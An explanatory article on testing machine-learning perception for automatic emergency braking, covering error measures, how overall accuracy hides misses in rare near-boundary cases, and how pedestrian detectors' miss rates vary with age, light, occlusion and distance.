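# Splitting Test Data into Corner-Case Categories for Machine-Learning Perception in Automatic Emergency Braking

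## What an emergency brake has to decide from its sensors

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a driver-assistance function that brakes a car without driver input when it predicts a collision ahead. It relies on a forward-facing camera, a radar or both. In many designs, a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, picks out the people and vehicles in the camera image. AEB mainly targets rear-end crashes and collisions with pedestrians. In 2019, the US had nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, with 1,798 deaths. In the same year, 6,272 pedestrians died in traffic. Both counts come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in its 2024 rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*.

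The system always chooses between two actions: apply, which means starting or continuing to brake, and release, which means leaving the brakes off or ending braking. Release is obviously right nearly all the time, so a test set drawn from ordinary driving consists mostly of easy cases, and a single score for the whole set is a poor measure of how the system handles the few close ones. Test engineers can address this by splitting the data into categories (often called "slices" in machine-learning papers), which are subsets defined by a written rule and scored separately. Choosing useful categories requires some knowledge of how the system makes braking decisions and how they go wrong.

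### From radar echo to brake command

Suppose a car is travelling along a country road at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Sixty metres ahead, a pedestrian is walking towards the road and will step into the car's path at about the moment the car gets there. SMIRK is an open-source research brake that runs only in a driving simulator, and the way it handles such an approach is fully public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, by its developers Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), lists the processing step by step.

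The radar first detects an object, tracks it from one moment to the next and measures its speed relative to the car. Ordinary code then predicts whether the two will collide. It calculates the time to collision (TTC) by dividing the distance to the object by the closing speed, assuming both keep their present motion. If the object is 60 metres away and the closing speed is 15 metres per second, the TTC is 4 seconds. Once the TTC drops below 4 seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network.

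That network is a version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. It draws boxes around possible pedestrians and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developers have to choose a confidence threshold, the score at which the software starts to treat a box as a pedestrian. In SMIRK the threshold is 0.448, so the software ignores a box that scores 0.44.

A detection then has to pass two checks. One uses a second trained network, which compresses the image heavily and tries to rebuild it. The network rebuilds images well when they resemble the training data, so a badly rebuilt image is probably unfamiliar, and SMIRK rejects the detection. The other check applies hand-written rules of thumb, for example that pedestrians do not float above the ground. If the detection passes both, the software sends the brake signal. The first version of SMIRK always brakes at full power.

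Five of SMIRK's seven software parts are ordinary code and two are trained models. Other designs divide the work differently. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) built a simplified AEB entirely out of rules and fed it road users' positions from drone recordings, so it had no images to interpret. It projects each road user's movement five seconds ahead and looks for paths that meet. If a predicted collision persists for more than 0.3 seconds, the system brakes moderately once the TTC falls below 1.6 seconds and fully below 0.6 seconds. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) uses a trained model for the decision to brake as well. This difference affects testing, because an engineer can read a rule and work out where it will switch from release to apply,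 but the practical way to find that out for a trained model is to try it on many inputs.

An AEB system also has to decide when to stop braking. The motoring writer Mihalascu explains in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* that the system keeps reassessing the situation as the car slows, and may release the brakes if the vehicle ahead pulls away or moves out of the car's path. Many systems also let the driver override the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator. The exact release logic varies by car model.

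The whole approach, from first detection until the car stops or passes the pedestrian, is one encounter. SMIRK's camera takes ten images a second, so the last four seconds alone yield about 40 images, each much like the one before. Detecting the pedestrian correctly in all of them is therefore evidence about only one encounter.

The operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system has to work, determines which cases belong in the test. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow: single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. A failure to detect a pedestrian at night would fall outside this ODD.

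### Counting right and wrong decisions

Each test case has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the situation required braking and whether the system braked. Betschinske and Peters arrange these outcomes in a two-by-two table. Researchers disagree about when braking is "required", but the table works the same way under any definition.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports simulations of a last-resort brake for automated vehicles in many randomly varied trials. In one set of trials, an object crossed the vehicle's path. Braking could have avoided a collision in 34,663 of these trials and was unnecessary in another 71,497 because there was no collision to avoid.

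| | System braked | System did not brake |
|---|---|---|
| **Braking required** | 26,276 (true positive) | 8,387 (false negative: a miss) |
| **Braking not required** | 799 (false positive: a false activation) | 70,698 (true negative) |

Five measures follow from the four cells.

| Measure | What it divides | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions by all cases | 96,974 / 106,160 = 91.3% |
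| Recall | True positives by all cases requiring braking | 26,276 / 34,663 = 75.8% |
| Miss rate | Misses by all cases requiring braking | 8,387 / 34,663 = 24.2% |
| Precision | True positives by all cases in which the system braked | 26,276 / 27,075 = 97.0% |
| False activation rate | False activations by all cases not requiring braking | 799 / 71,497 = 1.1% |

Recall and miss rate use only the top row of the first table, so they always add up to 100%. Some papers, including *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017), report an error rate, which is one minus accuracy. Part of this brake's 24% miss rate is a design choice, because the brake is a backup and leaves crossings that stay visible for several sensor scans to another system in the vehicle.

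Each measure is less reliable when the row or column used to calculate it contains few trials. The same study also simulated a vehicle ahead braking, and the system missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions in that set. Almost every trial required braking. The system activated falsely in 4 of the 18 that did not, which gives a false activation rate of 22%.

Trigger logs from real cars are enough to calculate precision but not recall, because they contain no trigger for a pedestrian the system never detected. *Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events* (2026) describes a production system that sorts thousands of braking events a day into true, false and delayed triggers; the false and delayed ones together make up less than 5%. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* describes a learned brake that ran for its first 10 million kilometres in "shadow mode", in which the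 software logs its decisions but does not apply the brakes. Experts reviewed every trigger.

Counting true negatives makes no sense when scoring the object detector image by image, because any image contains countless patches with no pedestrian and no box. Borg and colleagues therefore report false positives per image instead of a false activation rate. They also count a detection as false if its box overlaps the pedestrian's true outline too little, even when braking would be right. Because a false positive for the detector is not always a false activation of the brakes, the two need separate tables.

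### Two hazards and one threshold

If the system misses a pedestrian, that person may die. Needless hard braking is also dangerous because a driver following behind has no reason to expect it, and NHTSA warns that it may cause rear-end crashes. The agency considers extra deceleration below 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, unlikely to lead to a crash. Betschinske and Peters add that false activations cause discomfort and make users lose trust in the system.

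Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian for SMIRK as very high in severity but also high in controllability, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking, their term for a false activation, as slightly lower in severity, though it can be fatal, and very low in controllability, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. The controllability rating for missed pedestrians is open to question because it depends on the driver watching the road, and an emergency brake matters most when the driver isn't watching.

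Both hazards depend on the confidence threshold. If developers lower it, the system acts on weaker detections, so it misses fewer pedestrians but brakes more often for things that are not pedestrians. Raising it has the opposite effect. If the model's scores for pedestrians overlap with its scores for everything else, changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. A better sensor or a better model can reduce both errors.

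*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) illustrates the trade-off between missing real obstacles and confirming false ones. It describes a camera check that confirms or rejects obstacles found by radar. The developers tried six thresholds and chose 0.025, at which the check confirmed 99.4% of real obstacles, but about a third of its confirmations were false (a precision of 66.4%). A threshold of 0.080 gave a better F1 score (0.831 against 0.796), but F1 weights precision and recall equally, and the developers put recall first.

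SMIRK's developers came at the problem from the other side. They chose 0.448 to hold false positives to 0.1% of images in their validation data, and checked misses against a separate limit. (The two thresholds belong to different models with different scales, so 0.025 is not "more lenient" than 0.448 in any useful sense.)

Hand-written settings involve the same trade-off between missing collisions and braking needlessly. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an emergency brake for a simulated driving challenge. One early configuration triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also triggered in 29 of 46 sampled drives that needed no braking. Most of the false triggers came from cars parked along the kerb. When a parked car was viewed at an angle, the lower corners of its bounding box extended beyond its wheels and into the planned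 path.

Carmakers have used the trade-off to argue against stricter regulation. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) quotes an industry petition predicting that the US rule would lead to more false activations and new rear-end collisions. This forecast comes from an interested party, and NHTSA replies, in effect, that manufacturers have strong reasons to suppress false activations and have done so with earlier technologies.

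### The braking boundary and the model's decision boundary

A similar approach could happen on a town street, with the car again doing 15 metres per second and 60 metres away. The pedestrian is 6 metres from the edge of the car's path, walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, with a kerb 2 metres short of the path. She reaches the kerb after 2.7 seconds, when the car is 20 metres away. The correct decision is release if she stops there and apply if she keeps walking. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 14 metres to stop, which leaves 6 metres, or 0.4 seconds, in which to start braking.

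The braking boundary is the set of physical situations at which the correct decision changes from releasing the brakes to applying them. In this encounter, that change occurs during the pedestrian's last step before the road. The boundary's position depends on where she and the car are, how they are moving and how well the tyres grip, but not on the car's camera.

The model's decision boundary is the set of inputs, which for a camera system are images, at which the trained model's output changes. A darker coat or a low sun might lower the pedestrian's score from 0.46 to 0.43, which in SMIRK would change the output from yes to no, although she is in as much danger as before. Or she might step off the kerb while her image hardly changes and the output stays the same. Even perfect recognition would not determine whether to brake, because a TTC that assumes constant motion predicts a collision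 until she stops. SMIRK's ODD avoids this difficulty by excluding pedestrians who change speed.

No one can map the model's decision boundary completely, because the number of possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels is 256 raised to the power 1,800,000, according to Dreossi and colleagues. But many recognition errors make no difference to the outcome, such as misclassifying a distant object that the car will never come near. Dreossi and colleagues therefore analyse a simulated AEB under two extreme assumptions, that the classifier is always right and that it is always wrong, to find the situations in which a wrong classification may affect safety. They then concentrate their testing on those situations.

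A corner case is a rare or difficult input on which a perception model is likely to err, though definitions vary. For an emergency brake, the most important corner cases are near-boundary cases, in which a small change in position, timing or object would change the correct braking decision. Examples include a pedestrian at the kerb and a car parked just outside the lane.

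## How a high overall score can hide missed braking

Common situations dominate the data used to train automated vehicles, according to *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for finding unusual situations. Simple arithmetic shows how badly a system can do in a rare category, such as near-boundary cases, while its overall accuracy stays high.

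### Accuracy as a weighted average

Suppose a test set contains n encounters and a written rule puts each of them in exactly one category. Category k has nₖ encounters, and the system gets mₖ of them wrong. The category's error rate is eₖ = mₖ/nₖ, and its share of the test set is wₖ = nₖ/n. The overall error rate e is the total number of errors divided by n:

e = (m₁ + m₂ + …)/n = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

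The second step works because mₖ/n equals (nₖ/n) × (mₖ/nₖ). Overall accuracy is 1 − e, and the shares sum to 1, so overall accuracy is also the average of the category accuracies, weighted by category size. If a category makes up 0.3% of the test set and the system's accuracy in it falls from 100% to 0%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.3 percentage points.

The same formula limits the error rate in each category. No term in the sum can be negative, so wₖeₖ cannot be larger than e, and eₖ cannot be larger than e/wₖ. An error rate also cannot exceed 1, so eₖ can be as high as the smaller of 1 and e/wₖ. With an overall error of 1%, a category holding half the data can have an error rate of at most 2%. A category holding 5% of the data can reach 20%, and the model can be wrong on every example in a category holding 1% or less.

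*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021), a paper on training models to do better on their hardest cases, proves the same formula for the worst-handled share of a dataset when the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The error rate on such a model's worst 1% of cases depends only on its overall error rate, so selecting the hardest cases by what the model got wrong adds no information beyond the overall score. Categories have to be defined by the situation, such as the distance or the light, and not by the model's mistakes.

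### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Two models, A and B, go through the same 100,000 encounters, which fall into four categories. Errors in the two release categories are false activations, and errors in the two apply categories are misses.

| Category | Encounters | Model A: error rate | Model A: errors | Model B: error rate | Model B: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
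| Clear release | 95,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 0.3% | 285 |
| Near-boundary release | 3,500 | 4% | 140 | 5% | 175 |
| Clear apply | 1,200 | 1% | 12 | 1% | 12 |
| Near-boundary apply | 300 | 40% | 120 | 10% | 30 |
| **All** | **100,000** | **0.37%** | **367** | **0.50%** | **502** |

Model A has an accuracy of 99.63%, but it fails to brake in 40% of the near-boundary encounters that require braking, such as when a pedestrian reaches the kerb and keeps walking. These encounters make up only 0.3% of the test set, less than the overall error rate of 0.37%, so the limit e/w is above 1. The model could have missed all 300 of them and still scored 99.63%.

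A system that never brakes would score 98.5%, because not braking is correct in 98,500 of the 100,000 encounters. A perfect system would score only 1.5 percentage points higher.

Model B has the lower accuracy, at 99.50%, yet it misses only 42 required brakings, while Model A misses 132. But Model B also makes 460 false activations, compared with 235 for Model A. Someone choosing by accuracy would pick Model A, mostly because it does slightly better on the 95,000 easy encounters.

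### What other single scores still hide

Few engineers would judge an emergency braking system by accuracy alone, and several other measures account better for how rare braking is.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Never brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.63% | 99.50% | 98.50% |
| Recall | 91.2% | 97.2% | 0% |
| Precision | 85.3% | 76.0% | undefined |
| F1 | 0.882 | 0.853 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 95.5% | 98.4% | 50% |

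Recall leaves out the 98,500 release encounters, so the system that never brakes scores zero and Model B comes out ahead. But recall is also a weighted average. Clear cases make up 80% of the encounters that require braking, and near-boundary cases make up the other 20%. Model A misses 8.8% of these encounters overall, so its near-boundary miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 44%. A different model that missed 132 clear cases and no near-boundary ones would have the same recall of 91.2%, but its developers would have a different fault to fix.

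Recall also doesn't count false activations. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* reports staged tests with an instrumented golf cart, which braked in all 33 sessions with a real threat, for a recall of 100%. It also braked in all three sessions in which objects were near its path but not in it, the only staged sessions that tested the release decision. Over all 36 sessions, it made the right decision 92% of the time, the same as a cart that always brakes.

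Recall also weights all misses equally. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene in which a detector found five of nine road users and made no false detections, giving 100% precision and 55.6% recall. Two of the four missed road users, including a cyclist, were critical to safety, but precision and recall would have been the same if none of the four had been.

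F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, ranks Model A ahead in the invented example, as accuracy does. In the golf cart's camera check, the threshold that the developers passed over had both the better F1 score and the better accuracy (83.3% against 74.4%), but it rejected 29 of 159 real obstacles, while the threshold they chose rejected one.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of release encounters in which the system correctly leaves the brakes off. It is the best measure in the table because it puts Model B ahead and gives the system that never brakes only 50%. But it still averages over easy and difficult cases within each action. If Model A's error rate in near-boundary release encounters rose from 4% to 20%, the car would brake needlessly 560 more times, but balanced accuracy would fall only from 95.5% to 95.2%.

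Average precision uses the model's confidence scores before any threshold turns them into decisions. It sorts all cases from the highest score to the lowest, calculates the precision of the list down to each case that requires braking, and averages these values. Suppose a third invented model ranks the 1,200 clear apply cases first, then the 3,500 near-boundary release cases, then the 300 near-boundary apply cases, and the clear release cases last. Its average precision is 0.86, even though it ranks the near-boundary cases in exactly the wrong order, giving every pedestrian who stops at the kerb a higher score than any who steps out.

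A measure that doesn't depend on a threshold also cannot show how many cases a car will miss at the threshold it uses for braking. A related measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For the golf cart's camera check, the AUC was 0.898 whether the threshold led to one miss or 29.

Some measures use the categories directly. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), a paper on models that face new mixtures of groups, defines worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy in any group. It also reports group-balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the groups' accuracies. Model A has a worst-group accuracy of 60% and a group-balanced accuracy of 88.7%, compared with 90% and 95.9% for Model B. Both measures reveal the problem, but only because the categories were already drawn in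 a useful way. Merging the two apply categories would raise Model A's worst-group accuracy from 60% to 91.2% without changing how it brakes.

### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

The usual name for this problem, "hidden stratification", comes from medicine. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases, which may affect how a model performs. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. If the test set has only the broad label, nobody can tell which kinds the model misses.

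In one experiment, a radiologist added finer labels to hip X-rays on which an existing network had done extremely well (AUC 0.994). The network found 98.1% of the 643 fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. It missed subtle fractures at about five times the overall rate, and doctors would presumably value a second opinion most on these.

Another experiment used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays to study the detection of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing the errors of a well-known type of model noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test images for drains and scored the two groups separately. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The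 overall score therefore came mostly from patients already in treatment, while the model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for four traits that put a subset at risk: rarity, unreliable labels, subtle distinguishing features, and a misleading cue, such as the drain, that the model has learned to rely on. Near-boundary apply cases have at least two of these traits. They are rare, and their distinguishing features are subtle, because a pedestrian about to step off the kerb looks much like one about to stop.

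In medicine, *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to evaluate each relevant subset separately, and describes such results as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Developers can do this only if the test set records the information that defines the subsets. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to patients do not always correspond to the information developers have. The same could easily be true of driving data, where a file may record the weather and the time of day but not how far the pedestrian was from the kerb.

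### Pedestrian detectors by age, light, occlusion and distance

The studies below test object detectors on single images rather than whole encounters, so their miss rates are not rates of missed braking. However, they show how much the result for one category can differ from the overall figure.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four public datasets and labelled the pedestrians by hand as adults or children. One widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, missed 5.2% of the adults and 26.1% of the children. Because only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels (2.9%) were children, its combined miss rate was 5.9%, just 0.7 percentage points above the adult rate. Children were such a small share of the total that the combined rate could have been 5.9% even if the detector had missed every child.

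All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, with average miss rates of 43.9% for children and 23.8% for adults. Li and colleagues suggest this is partly because children take up fewer pixels. The test was fairly lenient, because they labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found the same pattern in each of the 24 best performers from an earlier generation of detectors.

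Darkness makes detection harder for everyone. In Li and colleagues' data, the average miss rate for adults doubled from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night, and for children it rose from 41.3% to 63.2%. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, tested more recent detectors on images from European cities. These are their results for YOLO26x, a detector from the same family as SMIRK's, after training on daytime images only:

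| Pedestrians | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable" (mostly visible and not too small) | 4% | 10% |
| Small | 11% | 17% |
| Occluded (partly hidden) | 22% | 36% |
| All | 15% | 19% |

The figures are log-average miss rates, the standard score in this field. To calculate one, the tester measures the miss rate at nine confidence thresholds, each chosen to produce a set number of false positives per image, from 0.01 to 1. The score is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates, so it averages over thresholds as well as over pedestrians.

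The overall figure rises by 4 percentage points at night, less than the rise in any of the three categories. This is probably because the day and night images contain different mixes of pedestrians, so the weight of each category changes along with its error rate. Retraining can also close the overall gap between day and night without closing it in every category. George and colleagues also retrained another detector, Pedestron, on real night images, which cut its overall miss rate at night from 20% to 14%, the same as its original daytime rate. But the retrained detector still missed 7% of the "reasonable" pedestrians at night, compared with 4% by day for the original.

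Occlusion has the largest effect in most of these comparisons. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports a detector that missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. It also warns that a test that includes only the pedestrians the detector has found will over-represent hidden pedestrians who are easier to detect. The same bias would affect tests of any later stage of a braking system, such as a module that predicts where a pedestrian will walk, if engineers tested it only on successful detections.

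The miss rate also depends on which part of the body is hidden. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians whose joints had been marked in the images. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 22.5%. It was 21 percentage points higher on average when a lower-body joint was hidden than when the joint was visible, compared with a difference of 5 points for the eyes, ears and nose. A person standing behind a parked car typically has hidden legs and a visible head. The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than those seen from the front (by 3.0 points) or from behind (by 6.3 points), and a pedestrian crossing the road is usually side-on to the car.

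Nearby pedestrians are easier to detect than distant ones. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) based one category on stopping distance. They calculated that a car travelling at 30 km/h on a road with poor grip needs about 22 metres for an emergency stop, including processing time and a safety margin. At that distance, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high in their images. Clearly visible pedestrians at least that high in the image form the "foreground". The validation data contain 348 foreground pedestrians and 1,269 clearly visible pedestrians in the background.

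The team trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four designs, and compared the usual benchmark score with a miss rate for the foreground alone. MDLA-UP-34 came second on the benchmark, with an average of 10.5%, but last in the foreground, with 2.8%. FPN-ResNet-50 came last on the benchmark, with 11.6%, but second in the foreground, with 1.9%. The uncertainty ranges for these two foreground figures just touch, so their order is not certain. Every design did much better in the foreground than on the benchmark, so the overall score was not hiding a weak category. But the benchmark ranking depended largely on how well the designs found distant people for whom the car would not yet have to brake.

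### When an overall score is good enough

There are good reasons to use a single overall score. It is more stable than the category scores. Model A's accuracy is calculated from 100,000 encounters and its near-boundary miss rate from 300, so chance affects the miss rate much more. Confidence intervals can quantify the difference. A single score also makes models easier to compare. With four categories, Model A does better than Model B in two, does worse in one and ties in the other, and someone still has to decide which model is better overall.

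An overall score can also be a rough guide to performance in each category. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors with lower overall miss rates generally had smaller gaps between groups, and Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate and the smallest gaps. This supports using the overall score, but the gaps shrank only in absolute terms. A hidden right knee raised Cascade R-CNN's miss rate by 6.8 points, compared with its overall rate of 5.6%. Across all eight detectors, the rise was 22.7 points, compared with an overall rate of 22.5%. Relative to the overall miss rate, the rise was at least as large for the best detector as for the average one.

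Li and colleagues' figures for age fit the pattern less well. The detector YOLOX missed 12.6% of adults and 42.5% of children, while the detector CSP missed 37.7% and 50.4%. YOLOX did better on both groups, but its gap between them was more than twice as wide. Choosing by the overall score would have picked the better detector for both adults and children, but the score would have been a poor guide to how many children it would miss.

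The best argument for an overall score is that it can predict what will happen on the road. An error rate of 0.37% would mean about 370 wrong decisions in every 100,000 encounters. This requires, among other things, that the test encounters occur in the same proportions as in real driving. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), two of whom worked solely for the car-parts maker DENSO, propose in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* that developers specify the proportions in advance, for example 40% fine days and 10% rainy nights, and collect test data to match. They would still set a separate performance target for each driving condition, because in a safety-critical system the worst case matters more than the average.

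The other condition is that all errors are equally harmful, or that the score weights them by how harmful they are. Model B avoids 90 of Model A's misses and adds 225 false activations. If the harm from each type of error is fixed, Model B is better whenever a miss is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a false activation. Accuracy treats the two errors as equally harmful, which is unsuitable for emergency braking.

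The mix of categories can change which model scores higher, even if all errors count the same. Suppose both models are used in a city centre where clear release cases make up 80% of encounters, near-boundary release cases 15%, clear apply cases 2% and near-boundary apply cases 3% (also invented figures). If the error rates in each category stay the same, Model A scores 98.1% and Model B 98.7%. An engineer can calculate this for any mix of traffic from the category results, but not from the original overall scores of 99.63% and 99.50% alone.

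## Labelling when the brakes should be applied and what counts as a miss

To calculate the error rates of Models A and B, someone must first decide whether the car should have braked in each of the 100,000 encounters. This is easy when the road is empty but much harder when a pedestrian is at the kerb. Two test engineers who disagree about when braking is required can calculate different miss rates for the same system from the same recordings.

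### Three meanings of "required"

Betschinske and Peters distinguish three meanings of required braking in the literature on AEB testing. Braking may be required because the driver would want it, because the situation is critical by some objective measure, or because a collision would otherwise happen.

Two encounters show how much these meanings differ. In the first, a car travelling at 50 km/h passes within 40 centimetres of a cyclist, and neither changes course. In the second, a pedestrian walks towards the road and stops at the kerb just before the car passes.

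| Braking is required if... | Close pass | Pedestrian who stops at the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| the driver would want it | Depends on the driver | Probably, until she stops |
| the situation is critical | Yes if the measure is distance, no if it is TTC, because the paths never meet | Yes by TTC until she stops, because her predicted path crosses the car's |
| a collision would otherwise happen | No | No |

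Drivers' preferences affect whether they trust the system, but these preferences vary between drivers. A measure of criticality gives repeatable results once someone has chosen the measure and a threshold. However, the table shows that two common measures can give conflicting results for the same cyclist, and Betschinske and Peters quote an earlier dissertation's claim that there is no generally accepted definition of "dangerous".

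The outcome is the most definite of the three, but it relies on hindsight. In the earlier town-street example, the pedestrian reached the kerb while the car still had 0.4 seconds left to start braking, so a system could wait to see what she did. Suppose instead that she reaches the kerb when the car is 10 metres away, less than the 14 metres it needs to stop. The system then has to decide while she is still walking, yet the outcome label makes braking wrong if she stops and right if she keeps going. No system can reliably get both cases right, so a system's score will depend partly on how many pedestrians in the test happened to stop.

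The outcome is still the best basis for a miss rate, because the harm from a miss is a collision. For false activations, it helps to record the other two answers as well. Judged by outcome, braking for a pedestrian who stopped at the last moment and braking for a shadow are both unnecessary, but only the second is clearly a perception fault.

### Where the physical boundary lies

If an object is already in the car's path, the last moment for braking follows from the stopping distance:

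d = vτ + v²/(2a)

Here v is the car's speed, τ is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* uses this formula, plus a safety buffer, to set the length of the zone in which an obstacle can trigger the brakes.

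At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a car with a delay of 0.2 seconds covers 2.8 metres before it starts to slow down. It then needs 10.7 metres to stop at a deceleration of 9 m/s², roughly what a good car can manage on a dry road, or 19.3 metres at 5 m/s².

| Speed | Stopping distance at 9 m/s² | Stopping distance at 5 m/s² | TTC at the last moment for braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.5 m | 8.6 m | 0.7 s or 1.0 s |
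| 50 km/h | 13.5 m | 22.1 m | 1.0 s or 1.6 s |
| 70 km/h | 24.9 m | 41.7 m | 1.3 s or 2.1 s |

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane, 18 metres ahead of a car that is doing 50 km/h and not braking. If the label is based on a braking deceleration of 9 m/s², the car can travel another 4.5 metres before it has to brake, so the system has not yet made a mistake. If the label is based on 5 m/s², the car should have started braking 4 metres earlier, so the system has already missed. At any distance between 13.5 and 22.1 metres, the label depends entirely on which of these decelerations is assumed.

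Assuming too much grip is the more dangerous error. A system that starts braking at 13.5 metres passes a test based on 9 m/s², but on a road that allows only 5 m/s² the car hits the pedestrian at 33 km/h. *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark that tests driving software against realistic pedestrian movements in a simulator, estimates the probability of serious injury from the impact speed. Its formula gives about 38% at 33 km/h and 70% at 50 km/h, so the late braking still greatly reduces the risk.

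The same choice affects false activations. In their thesis *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, Gong and Wang (2026) examined 123 activations recorded on Volvo city buses in London. One of their two criteria counts an activation as false if the TTC is above the greater of 1.4 seconds and v/(2a). The second expression is the TTC at which a bus travelling at speed v would just stop short of a stationary object if it braked at a steady deceleration a. With the 3 m/s² that the criterion specifies, the limit for a bus at 40 km/h is 1.85 seconds. With 5 m/s², the maximum in the thesis's brake model, it would be 1.4 seconds. An activation at 1.6 seconds would therefore pass this criterion at 3 m/s² but count as false at 5 m/s².

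The boundary also depends on how the other road user is moving. If it is a car travelling steadily at 30 km/h, the car behind has to slow down by only 20 km/h, and the last moment to brake comes at a gap of 2.8 metres (at 9 m/s²) or 4.2 metres (at 5 m/s²). If the car in front is also braking, the gap has to be longer.

Some collisions are unavoidable by the time the system can detect the object. The corridor study identifies them by simulating each trial twice without sensor noise. In the first run the vehicle never brakes, and a collision means the trial was dangerous. In the second run it brakes as soon as a reaction is possible, decelerating at up to 7.5 m/s². If it still collides, the study classifies the collision as unavoidable and leaves it out of the miss rate.

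For objects crossing the vehicle's path, this rule excluded 93,840 of 128,503 collisions. The published counts imply that the system braked in about 12,400 of those excluded. Including them would raise the miss rate from 24% to about 70%. Excluding them is fair when counting the collisions the system failed to prevent, but braking would still have reduced the impact speed, so they should have a separate row in the results. Whether a collision is unavoidable also depends on the sensor. In these simulations the object was invisible until it entered the vehicle's path, but a camera that covers the pavement might have given the system time to stop.

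### When braking should end

A test also needs a label for when the brakes should be released. Braking should clearly end when the car has stopped, when the object has left its path, or when the vehicle ahead has pulled away. In one track-test scenario that Gong and Wang describe, a pedestrian starts to cross and then turns back to the kerb, so the correct decision changes from apply to release during the encounter.

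Using the same threshold to start and end braking can make the label switch to "release" too early. The braking controller in *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the deceleration needed to stop short of each object in the car's path. It brakes moderately if the largest of these values is at least 1.0 m/s² and hard if it is at least 3.5 m/s². Suppose a pedestrian is standing 25 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. The car needs 3.9 m/s² to stop in time, so the controller brakes hard. If the brakes deliver 9 m/s², then after one second the car is doing 18 km/h, is still 15.6 metres away and needs only 0.8 m/s². An image-by-image label based on this rule would change to "release" with the pedestrian still in the road. The car would roll forward until the required deceleration rose above 1.0 m/s² again, and then brake a second time. It is more sensible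 to keep the label at "apply" until the pedestrian has left the path or the car has stopped, and to allow lighter braking in the meantime.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scores brake release separately in a test where a pedestrian emerges from a hidden position. The test measures whether the model brakes in response, how often it brakes unnecessarily and whether it stays stopped. To qualify, a version of the model must have an unnecessary-braking rate of at most 10% and score at least 0.70 for staying stopped.

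Braking can also end too early because the system loses the object. Suppose the car has slowed to 36 km/h and is 5.6 metres from the pedestrian, just enough distance to stop if it keeps braking at 9 m/s². The detector then misses her in three images in a row, or 0.3 seconds at ten images a second, and the controller releases the brakes at once. When she reappears, the brakes need another 0.2 seconds to act. By then the car has rolled 5 metres, and it hits her at 34 km/h.

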